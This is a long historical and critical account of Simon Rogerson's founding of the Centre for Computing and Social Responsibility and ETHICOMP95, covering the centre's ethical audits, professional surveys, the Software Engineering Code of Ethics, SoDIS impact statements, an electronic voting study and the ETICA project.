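# Simon Rogerson and the founding of the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility

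## How the centre was founded, 1994 to 1995

Simon Rogerson is a British specialist in computer ethics, the study of the moral and social questions raised by building and using computers. He worked in industrial computing for eleven years before becoming a lecturer in Leicester in 1983. In March 1995 he launched the Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility (CCSR) at De Montfort University, which he directed until 2010. The centre opened together with ETHICOMP95, the first in a series of computer ethics conferences that Rogerson founded with the American philosopher Terrell Ward Bynum. Most of the evidence about how the centre and the conferences began comes from Rogerson or his university. The universities' trade press also covered the launch, but much of its coverage consists of Rogerson's own statements.

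### The field before 1995

Bynum's *A Very Short History of Computer Ethics* (2000) traced the subject to Norbert Wiener, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who worked on an anti-aircraft cannon during the Second World War. The gun had to track a plane, predict its path and pass the result to the part that fired. Wiener and some colleagues developed cybernetics, the science of information feedback systems, from their work on this problem. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), Wiener considered how such machines would affect society, but he did not use the name "computer ethics". That name came from Walter Maner. While teaching medical ethics in 1976, Maner noticed that a case often raised new considerations when a computer was involved. He defined the field as the study of ethical problems that computers aggravate, transform or create. In 1985 James Moor wrote that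 the typical problem involves a "policy vacuum", in which a computer gives people a new power but they have no rule for using it, or only a poor one. Deborah Johnson took a more conservative view in her textbook *Computer Ethics*, published the same year. She held that computers gave a new twist to old questions of privacy, ownership, power and responsibility, but created no wholly new ones.

All of this work was American, and so was most of the organisation behind it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the American society of computing professionals, adopted a code of ethics in 1973. *20 years of ETHICOMP* (Stahl and Ess, 2015) records that philosophers interested in computing held their first stand-alone conference in 1986. Bynum's university hosted a National Conference on Computing and Values in August 1991, with six tracks ranging from teaching to computer crime, according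 to Southern Connecticut State University's *Computer Ethics Issues In Academic Computing*. Britain had interested individuals. Rogerson and Bynum (1995), in *Cyberspace*, named Duncan Langford at the University of Kent, who had drawn up a framework for research ethics committees in computer science. They noted that the British Computer Society and the Institute of Data Processing Management (IDPM) had recently seen the need for new codes, but they pointed to the United States for journals, research centres, textbooks and university modules. Stahl and Ess recalled that people in a pub in 1995 would typically not have understood anyone who mentioned an interest in ethics and computing. That is an impression, and Stahl worked at the centre, but it is consistent with how little British activity was recorded.

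### From Thorn to the Computer Ethics module

Rogerson came to the subject from computing rather than philosophy. *Curriculum Vitae* (Rogerson, 2022) lists a degree in computational science from Dundee in 1972 and a post as a programmer at Thorn Lighting from the same year. He rose to senior systems analyst, became technical systems manager at Thorn EMI in 1976 and computer services manager in 1981, and left in 1983 for a senior lectureship at Leicester Polytechnic, now De Montfort University.

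Rogerson's teaching stayed close to professional practice. In 1990 the School of Computing Sciences started a degree in Business Information Systems, with Rogerson as founding course leader. Short (2021), in *Papers of Simon Rogerson, Emeritus Professor of Computer Ethics*, a notice from the university's archive, described his final-year module, Systems Development Management, which had a component on professionalism covering responsibility, integrity, confidentiality and impartiality. In October 1994 he introduced a whole module called Computer Ethics, on the social setting in which computing takes place. According to Short, it was the School's first ethics module. Rogerson sorted and listed the archive's papers himself, so Short's notice is not fully independent, but the dates fit Rogerson's publication record. Until 1994 he wrote mostly on strategic planning and management support systems,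 often with his colleague Christine Fidler. His shift to ethics began with a working paper that year on ethics as "the guardian of society", and from 1995 the list includes many papers and talks on the subject.

In an interview for ACM Computers & Society's *Making A Difference Award (2005)*, Rogerson said that as a lecturer he had to give students a sense of how computing worked in practice, which meant explaining why systems succeed or fail. In industry he had seen little success and a great deal of failure, which he thought typical of the profession at the time. By the early 1990s he had decided that systems failed because computing people considered their development from too few perspectives. He then found Johnson's writings, and was struck that philosophers were looking into computing for explanations while he, as a practitioner, was looking for solutions outside the field.

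Rogerson and Bynum made the complaint about narrowness clearer in a 1995 article, arguing that development methods had dealt mainly with technological and economic questions and needed to include social and ethical ones. A team could follow ordinary good practice and meet the specification, yet still produce a system that its users resisted or that harmed people nobody had consulted. On this view, attention to ethics is a matter of conscience and also helps prevent projects from failing. Teams that consider the people affected should therefore fail less often, which could be tested.

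Rogerson's own group made an early attempt to support his diagnosis. *Ethical Analysis of Software Failure Cases*, by Rahanu, Davies and Rogerson, analysed one failed system in full and summarised similar analyses of nine more. It found that neglect of professional duties frequently accompanied failure. But because all ten cases were failures, they cannot show whether developers neglect the same duties just as often on projects that succeed. If they do, neglect does not explain the failures. Rogerson's years at Thorn have the same weakness as evidence, since he saw few successes to compare with the failures. His diagnosis was reasonable for a practitioner, but in 1995 it remained a conjecture.

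### The launch

Times Higher Education announced an international conference at De Montfort University from 28 to 30 March, with a particular focus on uses of the Internet, and listed Rogerson as the contact. According to Rogerson's CV, the sponsors were Pitman Publishing, the IDPM and a body he lists as IAM. He had or was forming ties with at least two of them. He had belonged to the IDPM since 1986 and had been the founding chairman of its East Midlands branch, and Pitman published a book by Fidler and Rogerson the following year.

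Rogerson opened the conference by describing a society in turbulence, in which technology was restructuring organisations and changing what people's jobs involved. He told the delegates that the more information a computer could process, the more of the world it could turn into information, and he found this both exciting and very concerning.

The fullest report of the launch appeared a week later, on 7 April, in Times Higher Education's *Companies offered ethics advice* (1995). Delegates from 14 countries had given provisional backing to a worldwide network of centres, which would carry the discussion forward and inform people about responsible uses of computers. Rogerson was working on the plan with Bynum, who directed the Research Center on Computing and Society at Southern Connecticut State University. The alliance suited both men, because Bynum had been teaching and promoting computer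 ethics since the late 1970s and knew the American scholars, while Rogerson had a base in Europe and influence with practitioners through the IDPM. Rogerson joined the advisory board of Bynum's centre in the same year.

The network had been agreed only in principle, and it seems to have stayed looser than planned. In *Ethics and Information Technology*, Rogerson (1997) described an informal global network of researchers, some in applied ethics centres and others scattered through university departments. He attributed the growth of European interest over the previous two years to the European Union's commitment to an "Information Society", several national initiatives, and a number of major information systems disasters. These had little to do with Leicester, so although the centre opened at a good moment, some of the activity around it would probably have happened anyway.

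Rogerson announced a programme of research, consultancy, education and training. Times Higher Education (1995) reported that it was meant to stimulate debate and keep these issues high on the agenda of government, industry and commerce. The researchers would study how new communications affected work and the workplace. They would treat privacy, fraud and obscenity as core ethical issues, and would also address broader matters of social responsibility, including the devaluing of jobs and a possible gulf between people with and without access to information.

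The newspaper reported these promises without testing them. The CV does show some prompt political action. In 1995 Rogerson sent the Home Office a response to its Green Paper on identity cards. That year he and Bynum, with three others, also gave a paper on computing and public policy at the annual Westminster conference of PITCOM, the Parliamentary IT Committee, which Rogerson had joined in 1993. He also began a regular ethics column for practitioners in the IDPM's journal.

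### Ethical audits and hot spots

The most concrete offer to business was the ethical audit, a check of whether an organisation develops and uses its information systems responsibly. In April 1995 Rogerson still described it loosely, as "some sort of ethical audit". He had an idea of where an auditor should look but had not yet published a procedure.

The places to look were "ethical hot spots", points between a company's mission statement and its working computer system where ethical problems tend to arise. Many decisions about budgets, features and staffing are made between the two, and any of them can quietly undo the commitments in the mission statement. Rogerson's example, reported by Times Higher Education, was the bargaining in which users and managers settle what a new system will do and how much it will cost. He said this often involved a lot of political manoeuvring.

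Haggling over a budget can be an ethical matter because it can harm people who have no part in it. In an invented example, an insurance company promises in its mission statement to treat customers fairly. Its claims clerks ask for a screen on which they can correct wrong records, and they pad their list of requests because they expect cuts. The managers, who want the system early and cheap, quote a price for the screen that the clerks cannot check, and the screen is dropped. The two sides have misled each other a little, as people do when they bargain, and the finished system may run well. But a customer with a wrong record now has no remedy, and no customer took part in the negotiation. An auditor at this point could ask which features had been dropped, who had argued for each, and who would bear the consequences, and then compare the answers with the mission statement.

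Rogerson's hot spots lie in the making of a system, but Langford, the Kent researcher, applied the same idea to systems in use, proposing that company systems be inspected regularly, independently and objectively. The inspector would check whether safeguards existed for operators as well as users, whether the owners' expectations conflicted with the users', and whether anyone enforced the guidelines. Langford borrowed the word "audit" from accounting, where the books are checked against settled standards and the law obliges many companies to submit to the check. The ethical auditor had no settled standards to apply and no law requiring companies to take part. Langford observed that company policies on computer use were typically out of date or did not exist, so in many firms the auditor would have to help write the standard before measuring anything against it.

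Without powers of enforcement, an audit also reaches the wrong firms first. A company that invites an ethical auditor probably already worries about its conduct, while one with something to hide can decline, or commission the report and ignore it. The auditor depends on the client for access, and perhaps for a fee, and so has some reason to be gentle. Professional bodies might in theory have applied pressure by disciplining members who ignored the findings, but Rogerson came to doubt their reach. In *Start a Revolution in Your Head!*, a 2020 paper that he described as a viewpoint and not as research, he judged that such bodies had little influence on 97 percent of the world's software developers.

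A voluntary audit could still do some good. It could reveal a conflict while the system was still on paper and easy to change, and it could give the weaker party in a negotiation, usually the users, a written record to point to. Management also had a selfish reason to act on the findings if Rogerson was right that neglecting ethical issues, such as a system's effect on clerks or customers, caused projects to fail. Otherwise, with no inspector to compel them, hard-pressed managers could ignore the audit without consequence.

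### "Cyberspace: the ethical frontier"

Ten weeks after the conference, on 9 June 1995, Rogerson and Bynum set out the case for the field at greater length. Their article begins with people's dependence on computers. They argued that people exist to the institutions that serve them as numbers in a computer, such as a National Insurance number, a driving licence number or a bank account number. Someone without such numbers becomes an invisible non-citizen with little hope of help in times of need. They also argued that people who use computers well gain wealth and power, while the poor fall further behind as jobs, schooling and medical care move onto the network. They suggested that the public overlooks all this because computing spreads into everyday life unnoticed. They gave the example of the Vatican library, where the computers displaying copies of the illuminated manuscripts impressed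 visitors more than the manuscripts did.

Rogerson and Bynum divided the work into three strands, which had also been the main themes of the conference. Ethical development concerns the way people build systems. Developers should identify, debate and resolve the dilemmas around a proposed system, with the client and the users taking part. This strand includes the bargaining over cost and capabilities. Mary Prior, a colleague at De Montfort, had suggested a Hippocratic oath for computer professionals. Ethical technology concerns the devices and techniques themselves, which should be examined from an ethical standpoint before they are applied to a problem. Ethical application concerns the strategies that govern their use, above all in legislation and public policy. Here Rogerson and Bynum asked how society should cope with the resulting unemployment, how governments should deal with the exploitation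 of poor countries, and how to keep the poor from being excluded from an online world.

They argued for ethical technology by comparing information technology with drugs. The pharmaceutical industry, they wrote, meticulously weighs the pros and cons of a new product, because an ill-conceived one can injure or kill the person who takes it. Information technology can also do great damage and even threaten life, so it should undergo the same kind of scrutiny.

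The comparison works well for software that controls a radiotherapy machine or an aircraft, which can kill in ways that engineers can list and test for beforehand. It works much less well for the harms that take up most of the article. In a drug trial, doctors give a known substance at a known dose and count an outcome they chose in advance. A database has no dose and no single use, and the same one can help to pay pensions or help an employer to watch its staff. The devaluing of jobs takes years to appear and depends on how managers use the system. No test before release could determine whether a system will cause such harm, and Rogerson and Bynum partly conceded this when they treated application as a separate strand.

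Rogerson and Bynum also attributed the drug makers' care to the danger of the product and left out the regulator, who can compel testing by refusing a licence and keeping the product off the market. Computing had no general counterpart in 1995, and a call for voluntary scrutiny did not create one. The comparison still supports placing the burden of proof on those who introduce a powerful technology, who should have to give reasons for thinking it safe before other people are exposed to it. That principle is useful, but it is much weaker than a system of drug testing.

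The article was advocacy, and in places promotion. It claimed that ETHICOMP95 had put the United Kingdom at the cutting edge of research, but the two men who wrote it had organised the conference. The claim is also hard to reconcile with their own description of the field as already well established in America and only just starting in Britain.

### The mission in 1995 and in 2011

In July 2011, after Rogerson had retired as director, De Montfort University's leaflet *Centre for Computing and Social Responsibility* (2011) gave the centre's mission as addressing the social and ethical impacts of information and communication technologies through research, education and consultancy. These are three of the four activities in the centre's 1995 aims. The leaflet listed the fourth, training, as a service for clients' staff. It also described the centre as the only one of its kind in the UK, as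 Rogerson had in 1997. In both years the description was the centre's or the university's own.

By 2011 the centre's purpose had changed more than its methods. In 1995 Rogerson wanted to stimulate debate and keep government and industry aware of the subject. The 2011 mission has no such campaigning aim, and the leaflet containing it offers independent expertise to organisations that want "reputation-enhancing outcomes". The centre now specialises in the ethics of emerging technologies. A De Montfort University web page lists a wider audience of individuals, communities, organisations and governments, but it too describes a body that informs and advises.

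The university no longer offered an ethical audit, at least under that name. It offered privacy impact assessments, technology assessments, reviews of a client's computing practice, and early warning of system failure and escalating costs. The early warning turned Rogerson's old argument from failure into a commercial service. Companies do not appear to have become close partners. The leaflet mentions private organisations among those for whom the centre had done funded research, but eleven of its twelve key collaborations are academic, and the only one listed as "Industrial" is with Leicester City Council, a local authority.

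## Surveys, interviews, case studies and tools from the centre's research

Rogerson based his explanation of why systems fail on a belief about how people in computing think, and in the centre's longest-running study, researchers asked them about their views. In other projects, researchers studied people admired by colleagues for their conduct, wrote rules and a working method for developers, and advised governments on particular technologies.

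### Surveys of information systems professionals

Mary Prior, Rogerson and colleagues surveyed members of the Institute for the Management of Information Systems (IMIS), formerly the IDPM. IMIS paid for the work and published six reports titled *Is IT Ethical?*, covering 1998, 2000, 2002, 2004, 2006 and 2010. Respondents marked how strongly they agreed or disagreed with short statements about conduct at work. *The ethical attitudes of information systems professionals* (Prior, Rogerson and Fairweather, 2002) reported the first round in an academic journal. Older professionals tended to judge conduct more strictly than younger ones.

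The clearest reported changes came from the 2004 round. According to Onrec's *IT Ethics Gaining Attention with Launch of Fourth Bi-Annual Study* (2005), support for employers running ethics awareness programmes rose from 86 percent in 1998 to 93 percent in 2004. Respondents felt less able than before to refuse work they disagreed with and more resigned to cutting software tests when deadlines shortened. They were more confident that data were safe from outsiders but more worried about threats from inside the organisation.

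Onrec did not print the sample size or response rate, and the rise from 86 to 93 percent means little without them. If 100 members had answered in each round, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, compared with about one time in a thousand if 400 had answered. A low response rate would be a bigger problem than a small sample, because members who care about ethics are the most likely to return a questionnaire about it.

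The researchers called the study longitudinal, but repeated samples of an institute's members can show only how the membership's answers changed. Showing that individuals changed their minds would require questioning the same people each time. Membership changes as people join, retire and let subscriptions lapse, and since older professionals judged more strictly, an ageing membership would become stricter on average even if nobody's opinion had moved. The samples are also weak evidence about the wider trade, because the members had chosen to join a body with standards of conduct, and Onrec described them as already committed to ethical practice. If anything, this makes the findings about testing and refusing work more telling, since if committed members felt unable to resist commercial pressure, other developers probably found it no easier.

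Rogerson was a vice president of the sponsor, IMIS, from 2000 to 2014 and chaired its council from 2009 to 2013. The institute's chief executive used the 2004 results to call for international bodies to set standards. IMIS had an interest in finding that practitioners wanted guidance, though this does not make the answers false.

The 2006 round also questioned final-year students at a British university. A considerable proportion appeared to accept illegal copying of software and the use of an employer's computers for private profit. In *Exploring Motivations for Surprising views about Ethical Issues in Information Systems*, Prior, Rogerson and Fairweather acknowledged that respondents might have misread the statements or answered untruthfully, and that they could not explain their reasons by ticking a scale. They therefore gave student groups in Britain and Malaysia short stories to discuss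 online. In one, Abdul stays after work to print notices for a youth sports club on the employer's machines, while Jenny stays to do paid freelance programming that will help clear a student debt. Some students distinguished between the two cases by whether anyone made a profit. Others thought unauthorised use was wrong whatever the motive, and some excused a research student's use of university computers but not an employee's use of company computers.

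The discussions revealed reasons that the questionnaire had missed, but they took place on the teaching system used for the students' own ethics modules, where tutors could read them. One student asked who else had access. Students in that position may well write what they think an ethics lecturer wants to read.

Prior and Leigh later adapted the questionnaire for students in a joint study with American and Canadian colleagues. Nearly half of the British students accepted unauthorised copying of software for university work, and 67 percent accepted using the university's facilities for their own non-profit activities. A fifth did not care what a project was for as long as it was an interesting challenge, and another quarter were indifferent. On some questions, final-year students showed more ethical awareness than second-years. Most of the final-year students had spent a year in industry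 and may also have taken a computer ethics module, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of teaching, work and age.

### Life stories of moral exemplars

The surveys recorded what ordinary practitioners would tolerate. Chuck Huff, a psychologist at St. Olaf College in Minnesota, instead looked for people in computing with an outstanding moral record. Rogerson was the main British collaborator, and the US National Science Foundation supported the project.

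In *Craft and Reform in Moral Exemplars in Computing*, Huff and Rogerson described how a panel of seven computer ethics experts met in November 2002 to settle the criteria for choosing moral exemplars. An exemplar had to show either a sustained commitment to moral ideals in computing, including respect for humanity in general, or sustained moral virtue in practice. The panel also looked for decisions consistent with those ideals, a willingness to risk one's own interests for them, and a tendency to inspire other professionals. Panel members nominated 63 people from Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Any member could veto a name, which happened once. The researchers contacted 35 nominees and interviewed 24, of whom half were in Britain and nine were women.

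The published response rates do not match these numbers. Twenty-four out of 35 is 69 percent, but Huff and Rogerson gave 71.43 percent, which would be 25 people. A later presentation in *Good Computing* (Huff, 2008) gave 74 percent, which would be 26. Perhaps one or two people agreed to an interview that never took place. The discrepancy is too small to affect the findings.

Each interview lasted about three hours. The exemplars divided their careers into chapters and told 19 to 30 stories about them, including high and low points, turning points and the people who had influenced them. They also took a personality test. The researchers rated the stories for themes such as designing for users, noticing a need for reform and meeting opposition, and combined the ratings into separate indexes of craft and reform.

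Craftspeople worked through their technical skill. They saw users as people with needs, treated obstacles as problems to solve or negotiate, and believed their efforts helped. Alan Newell, who designed systems for disabled people, was one of Huff's examples. Reformers wanted to change organisations or the whole industry. They saw individuals as victims of injustice and obstacles as resistance from people with other interests. Huff's examples included Frances Grundy, who worked to bring women into computing. Reformers were gloomier about their work, partly because changing a system is hard and partly because they felt they were in a minority. Many interviewees mixed the two approaches, and pure craftspeople outnumbered pure reformers.

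The contrast is believable, and it shows that an ethical professional need not be a whistleblower or a campaigner. Huff and Barnard (2010) concluded in *Good Computing* that there are at least two routes to moral excellence in computing and almost certainly more, and 24 detailed life stories can support that claim. The interviews are much weaker evidence about causes. Extraverted exemplars scored higher on reform, with a correlation of 0.45, but the researchers had no comparison group of ordinary professionals from the same workplaces, so they could not tell whether a trait distinguished exemplars or just people whom a panel of academics would hear about.

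The same problem undermines one of the study's more hopeful conclusions. Huff and Rogerson found about as many exemplars in academia as in industry, and took this to suggest that neither sector's pressures drive out principled people. But far more computing people work in industry than in universities, so equal numbers would mean a much higher rate among academics, unless the panel, whose members worked in universities, knew more academics.

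Rogerson sat on the study's panel, was one of the people interviewed, and co-wrote the first findings. In the presentation, Huff introduced him as the founder of ETHICOMP and the first professor of computer ethics. Huff plotted him on a chart of the craft and reform indexes but did not name him as an example of either type, although founding a centre to change a profession's habits resembles reform. His selection shows that fellow specialists respected him, but it is not independent evidence of his standing, because he helped to choose the criteria and his centre supported the project.

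Huff later used the interviews to develop a model of what sustains good conduct over a career. In *Good computing*, Huff, Barnard and Frey (2008) proposed that such conduct depends on personality, how much morality is part of a person's sense of self, the surrounding organisation and skills. Skills matter most for teaching because a course can improve them more easily than it can change a student's temperament.

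### The Software Engineering Code of Ethics

Huff and Furchert (2014) reported in *Toward a Pedagogy of Ethical Practice* that none of the 24 exemplars mentioned a code of ethics in their interviews, even when the interviewer asked specifically about principles. Some of them had helped to write such a code. Rogerson had too, having worked on the Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice since the centre's first years.

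The code was a joint project of the ACM and the Computer Society of the IEEE, the international engineering institute. Rogerson was an executive member of their working group from 1995 to 2000. He, Donald Gotterbarn of East Tennessee State University and Keith Miller presented a version to the profession in the ACM's and the IEEE's magazines in November 1997, and announced in the same magazines in October 1999 that the societies had approved it. Gotterbarn was the first-named author both times. Rogerson was therefore one of the code's principal public authors, but the project was American-led and did not originate in Leicester.

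The code has 80 statements. Some directly concern the public, such as those saying that engineers should approve software only if they have good grounds to believe it safe, and should consider how disability or poverty may cut people off from its benefits. Another covers bargaining over cost and features. Engineers should make significant trade-offs clear to the employer and the client, obtain their acceptance, and make them available for users and the public to consider. In 1995 Rogerson had only identified this bargaining as an ethical hot spot, but the code made dealing with it a professional duty. It did not specify how an engineer should show a trade-off to the public when the employer wants it kept private.

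Huff and Furchert thought the exemplars did not mention codes because long practice had made the principles part of their skill, much as a fluent speaker does not recite grammar. That may be right, but the exemplars would be just as likely not to mention a code that had no influence on anybody. The interviews are not enough to determine which explanation is correct, and they took place only a few years after the societies approved this code. A better test would compare the decisions of engineers trained to use it with those of engineers who were not.

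Huff and Furchert also pointed out that engineers may know from the code that they should identify and address the ethical issues in their projects without knowing how to do so.

### Software Development Impact Statements

Gotterbarn and Rogerson's Software Development Impact Statement (SoDIS) is a method for identifying, before and during development, whom a software project may affect and how. Ordinary risk analysis covers the risk that a project will be late, exceed its budget or fail to work, and focuses mainly on the business paying for it. Gotterbarn (2001) argued in *Enhancing Risk Analysis Using Software Development Impact Statements* that this narrow view had contributed to significant failures. SoDIS adds social, professional and ethical risks, and considers more of the people who bear them. In *Responsible Risk Assessment with Software Development*, Gotterbarn and Rogerson (2005)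 described how the process and its supporting software use structured questions to connect each development task with the relevant stakeholders, meaning anyone with an interest in the outcome.

In an invented project that illustrates the steps, a town library wants a small system that emails readers about overdue books and suspends the accounts of those who do not respond.

1. The team lists the stakeholders. The library's managers and desk staff come first, since they asked for the system. The team then adds readers, people who share an email address with a reader, and readers who have no email.
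2. It lists the tasks in the project plan: load the old loan records, write the reminder message, program the suspension rule, and test the system.
3. It takes each task with each stakeholder and asks a fixed set of questions, such as whether doing the task as planned could harm these people or expose private information about them.
4. Where the answer is yes, it records the concern and changes the task or adds a new one.

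In this case, the reminder message names the overdue book. Pairing that task with "people who share an email address" reveals a privacy problem, because a husband could learn that his wife has borrowed a guide to divorce. The team removes the title from the message. Pairing the suspension rule with "readers who have no email" shows that the rule would punish people who had never received a warning, so the team adds a task to print letters. Neither fault would have delayed the project or broken its specification, and an ordinary risk analysis could easily have missed both.

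The method is thorough, but it takes a lot of work. Four tasks and five groups of stakeholders make 20 pairs, and ten questions about each pair make 200 answers. A plan with 100 tasks and 20 groups would need 20,000. Software can keep track of the answers, but people must still think about each one, and a tired team will start answering "no" by habit. The result also depends on the first step, because the team asks no questions about a group it forgot to list. Consulting the people on the list would help, because developers may guess wrong about the worries of readers without email.

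Gotterbarn and Rogerson reported that teams had applied SoDIS to projects in different fields on several continents, and that the wider analysis had reduced or eliminated the effects of many previously undetected risks. They took these successes as strong evidence that narrow project objectives are a root cause of failure in information technology. In *Developing Software in Bicultural Context*, Gotterbarn (2006) applied SoDIS to the design of software for Māori culture in New Zealand.

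That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. The successes suggest that the method finds problems, which is valuable in itself. Showing a cause would require a comparison with similar projects, as it would for the ten failure cases that Rogerson's group analysed. A risk that a team removes might not have made the project fail. The library's system, for example, would have embarrassed its readers but still worked. The method's developers also judged whether it had succeeded. So the trials support the moral case for SoDIS better than they support Rogerson's older argument that attention to ethics prevents failure.

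### The electronic voting study

In August 2001 the British government, the Electoral Commission and the Local Government Association jointly commissioned research on the obstacles to electronic voting (Hansard, 2002). In a written answer in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, a minister gave the cost as £84,910, slightly less than the £90,000 in Rogerson's CV. De Montfort University led the work, but the centre was not the main contributor. Lawrence Pratchett, a senior research fellow at the university, was the report's first-named author, and Rogerson and his colleague Ben Fairweather were two of the seven other authors.

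The report came out on 23 May 2002 and disappointed a government that hoped new technology would bring people back to the polls. Pratchett expected a minimal effect on turnout, because non-voters would be no more likely to vote electronically. According to BBC News, the researchers advised against large-scale remote electronic voting until the authorities had dealt with secrecy, security and public confidence. They wanted voters to have a choice of methods, including the traditional polling station, and Fairweather said any system must detect hacking immediately.

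The local government minister, Nick Raynsford, disagreed. Public Finance (2002) reported him as saying that many pilot schemes in the local elections three weeks earlier had been very successful, and that nobody had proved that electronic voting didn't affect turnout. Turnout had risen by as much as 12 percentage points in places such as Liverpool, but not at all in St Albans. A rise in one city is weak evidence that electronic voting increases turnout, since a closer contest or publicity around the pilot could also bring out voters.

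The Electoral Commission's review of all the pilots, *Modernising elections*, largely supported the researchers on this point. Turnout rose in most pilot areas, but the schemes that used voting technology appeared to have had no significant effect on it. The Commission had helped to pay for the De Montfort study, so it was not entirely independent, but it was judging real elections. It was more optimistic than the researchers about security, and considered that the pilots had established that the voting mechanisms were secure and reliable. Five years later, after the 2007 pilots, the Commission reported no significant security incidents or fraud, but found that all the pilots had carried an unnecessarily high level of risk, with insufficient testing and security.

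Fairweather and Rogerson also used focus groups to study how people would cope with electronic ballots. Their paper *Interfaces for electronic voting* starts from the principle that an election must accurately transmit and add up the uncoerced wishes of every voter. The requirements for this conflict. Extra passwords make a system more secure but shut out some disabled or inexperienced voters. Voting from home is convenient, but without a booth, a relative or an employer can watch. Focus groups can reveal such obstacles, though they cannot measure how many voters would face them.

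The centre's approach was most useful here because the researchers asked who might lose from a technology before the government committed to it, and later events partly supported their main warnings.

### ETICA and the growth of funding

While the voting study examined one technology that ministers already wanted, ETICA (Ethical Issues of Emerging ICT Applications) set out to study information and communication technologies that were still being developed. It ran from 2009 to 2011 under the European Union's research programme. The project's page at De Montfort University listed Bernd Stahl as coordinator and Rogerson as director of the host centre, so by then a younger colleague was leading the centre's largest project.

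The reason for starting early is that law tends to lag behind technology. Weckert and Lucas (2013), in *Professionalism in the Information and Communication Technology Industry*, a collection with a chapter by Stahl and Rogerson on the European landscape, argued that regulation always will because computing changes so quickly. ETICA's researchers read policy papers and research plans to find the technologies that governments and laboratories expected, and settled on eleven, including artificial intelligence, robotics, cloud computing and quantum computing. They then searched the ethics literature for the problems that scholars had connected with each.

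This method is orderly and can be checked, but it misses what its documents leave out. Policy papers describe what their writers hope to fund, and the least has been written about the ethics of the newest technology. Such a search collects concerns that people have already raised and is less likely to find a harm that nobody has yet imagined.

The grants listed in Rogerson's CV show how much larger the European projects were.

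| Project | Years | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility in the information age | 1999–2000 | Economic and Social Research Council | £16,000 |
| Electronic voting | 2001–2002 | UK government | £90,000 |
| Technology and social inclusion programmes | 2003–2004 | Office of the Deputy Prime Minister | £65,000 |
| Surveys of IT professionals | 2004–2010 | IMIS | £30,000 |
| ETICA | 2009–2011 | European Union | €900,000 |
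| Ethics of personal health monitoring | 2009–2012 | European Union | €1,000,000 |

The sterling grants with amounts listed in the CV, including several small ones for teaching and training, total £286,200 over about eleven years. ETICA alone was worth well over twice that. The comparison somewhat overstates the centre's European funding, because European grants of this kind pay for several institutions and the CV does not separate De Montfort University's share. The university coordinated ETICA but led only one part of the health monitoring project. The CV gives no amounts for several early projects, including those with American funding.

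Even so, the centre's funders had changed. IMIS had paid to learn what its members thought, and ministers had paid for advice on a policy they were about to adopt. The European Union paid for research on technologies that few people yet used, and this work moved the centre away from the working developers whose habits Rogerson had first set out to change.

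## The conferences, website and journals, and how widely they were used

Alongside its own research, the centre created a conference series, a website, an online library and a journal of conference papers for other scholars to use. Rogerson also founded a second journal and wrote a column for practitioners. Most figures on how widely these were used come from the organisers. The most informative are in the minutes of the committee that now runs the conferences, which needed accurate numbers to book rooms and set fees.

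### The first conference programme

The programme of ETHICOMP95, which Southern Connecticut State University keeps online, lists three keynote lectures and 25 other papers. Several speakers were American, and others came from Poland, Spain and the Netherlands. Their subjects included software licensing, teleworking, the deskilling of jobs and the duties of librarians.

Walter Maner, who had named the field in the 1970s, argued in his keynote that it had problems of its own, which would not exist if nobody had invented the computer. This mattered to a new research centre, because if computing raised only familiar problems, existing philosophy departments could deal with them. People usually settle a new case by comparing it with an old one, but Maner argued that some computing cases have no satisfactory comparison, so people have to find new principles and policies. But a failed search for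 an analogy may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough. His fallback position was that computing has at least transformed some old problems so much that they need special attention. Deborah Johnson, who thought computers gave old questions a new twist, could have accepted most of that.

In his keynote, Jacques Berleur compared professional codes from different countries and recommended a common framework for the member societies of the International Federation for Information Processing. Mary Prior argued for her Hippocratic oath in another paper.

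Elizabeth France, the United Kingdom's data protection registrar, had legal backing that Rogerson's proposed ethical auditors lacked. She pointed out that the Data Protection Act defined data as information in a form that equipment can process automatically, without mentioning computers, so the act, then ten years old, could also cover video recordings and smart chips. The law required her to keep a register of everyone who processed personal data, but she considered registration only a first step. She put more weight on the act's eight principles, which she hoped would create a culture of handling information with care.

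The abstract of van den Hoven's *Equal access and social justice* started from John Rawls's theory of justice, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off most and are attached to positions open to everyone. Rawls measured people's shares in "primary goods", the things anyone needs whatever their plans. Van den Hoven argued that access to information relevant to a person's legitimate purposes is also a primary good, so a just society must distribute it fairly. On this view, database designers, like the designers of tax systems, help to decide how goods are distributed.

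### Global information ethics

*Science and Engineering Ethics* published a set of the Leicester papers in 1996, including Maner's and Berleur's. In *Introduction and overview*, Bynum and Rogerson (1996) proposed that the papers could launch a second generation of the subject, "global information ethics". Because computing was spreading around the world and into every part of life, they thought its ethics had to become broader, deeper and more effective in making the technology democratic and empowering.

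The name covers both the claim that computing problems now cross borders and the claim that people in different cultures can share an ethics for dealing with them. The first is hard to dispute, since a newspaper can put a story online that is legal where its editors work and criminal where somebody reads it.

Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska made the strongest version of the second claim in her Leicester paper, *The computer revolution and the problem of global ethics*. She compared the computer with the printing press, which had changed European society so deeply that thinkers such as Kant and Bentham eventually produced new ethical theories for it. Because the computer revolution affects the whole world, she expected the ethics that grew out of it to be global too. Bynum later summarised her as predicting that computer ethics would eventually replace local ethical systems and become the ordinary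 ethics of the information age.

Her comparison gives limited support to this prediction. Kant and Bentham wrote their main works more than three centuries after Gutenberg built his press, and they disagreed about the foundations of morality. If computers follow the same pattern, they will lead to several rival theories, perhaps with worldwide followings, rather than one that everybody accepts.

James Moor took up the idea in his keynote at the second conference, in Madrid in November 1996. In *Reason, Relativity, and Responsibility in Computer Ethics*, he quoted Bynum and Rogerson and agreed with them about the global impact of computing. He then argued against two views that would leave the field with nothing to do. Under "routine ethics", ordinary rules cover every computing problem, just as they cover the theft of a computer. "Cultural relativism" leaves each question to local custom,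 which gives no answer when information passes through countries with different customs, or when a problem is too new for any country to have a custom for it.

Moor's alternative rests on core values that he thought every culture must respect to some degree to survive: life, happiness, ability, freedom, knowledge, resources and security. To be ethical, a person must also respect these values in others, since even villains want them for themselves. Moor applied this to six policies a website might adopt, ranging from planting a program that destroys the files on a visitor's hard disk to explaining what a cookie is and letting the visitor accept or refuse it. People might disagree about the policies in between, such as leaving a cookie and merely telling the visitor, but nobody taking an ethical point of view would defend destroying the files. His general point was that many policies can be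 acceptable, but not all.

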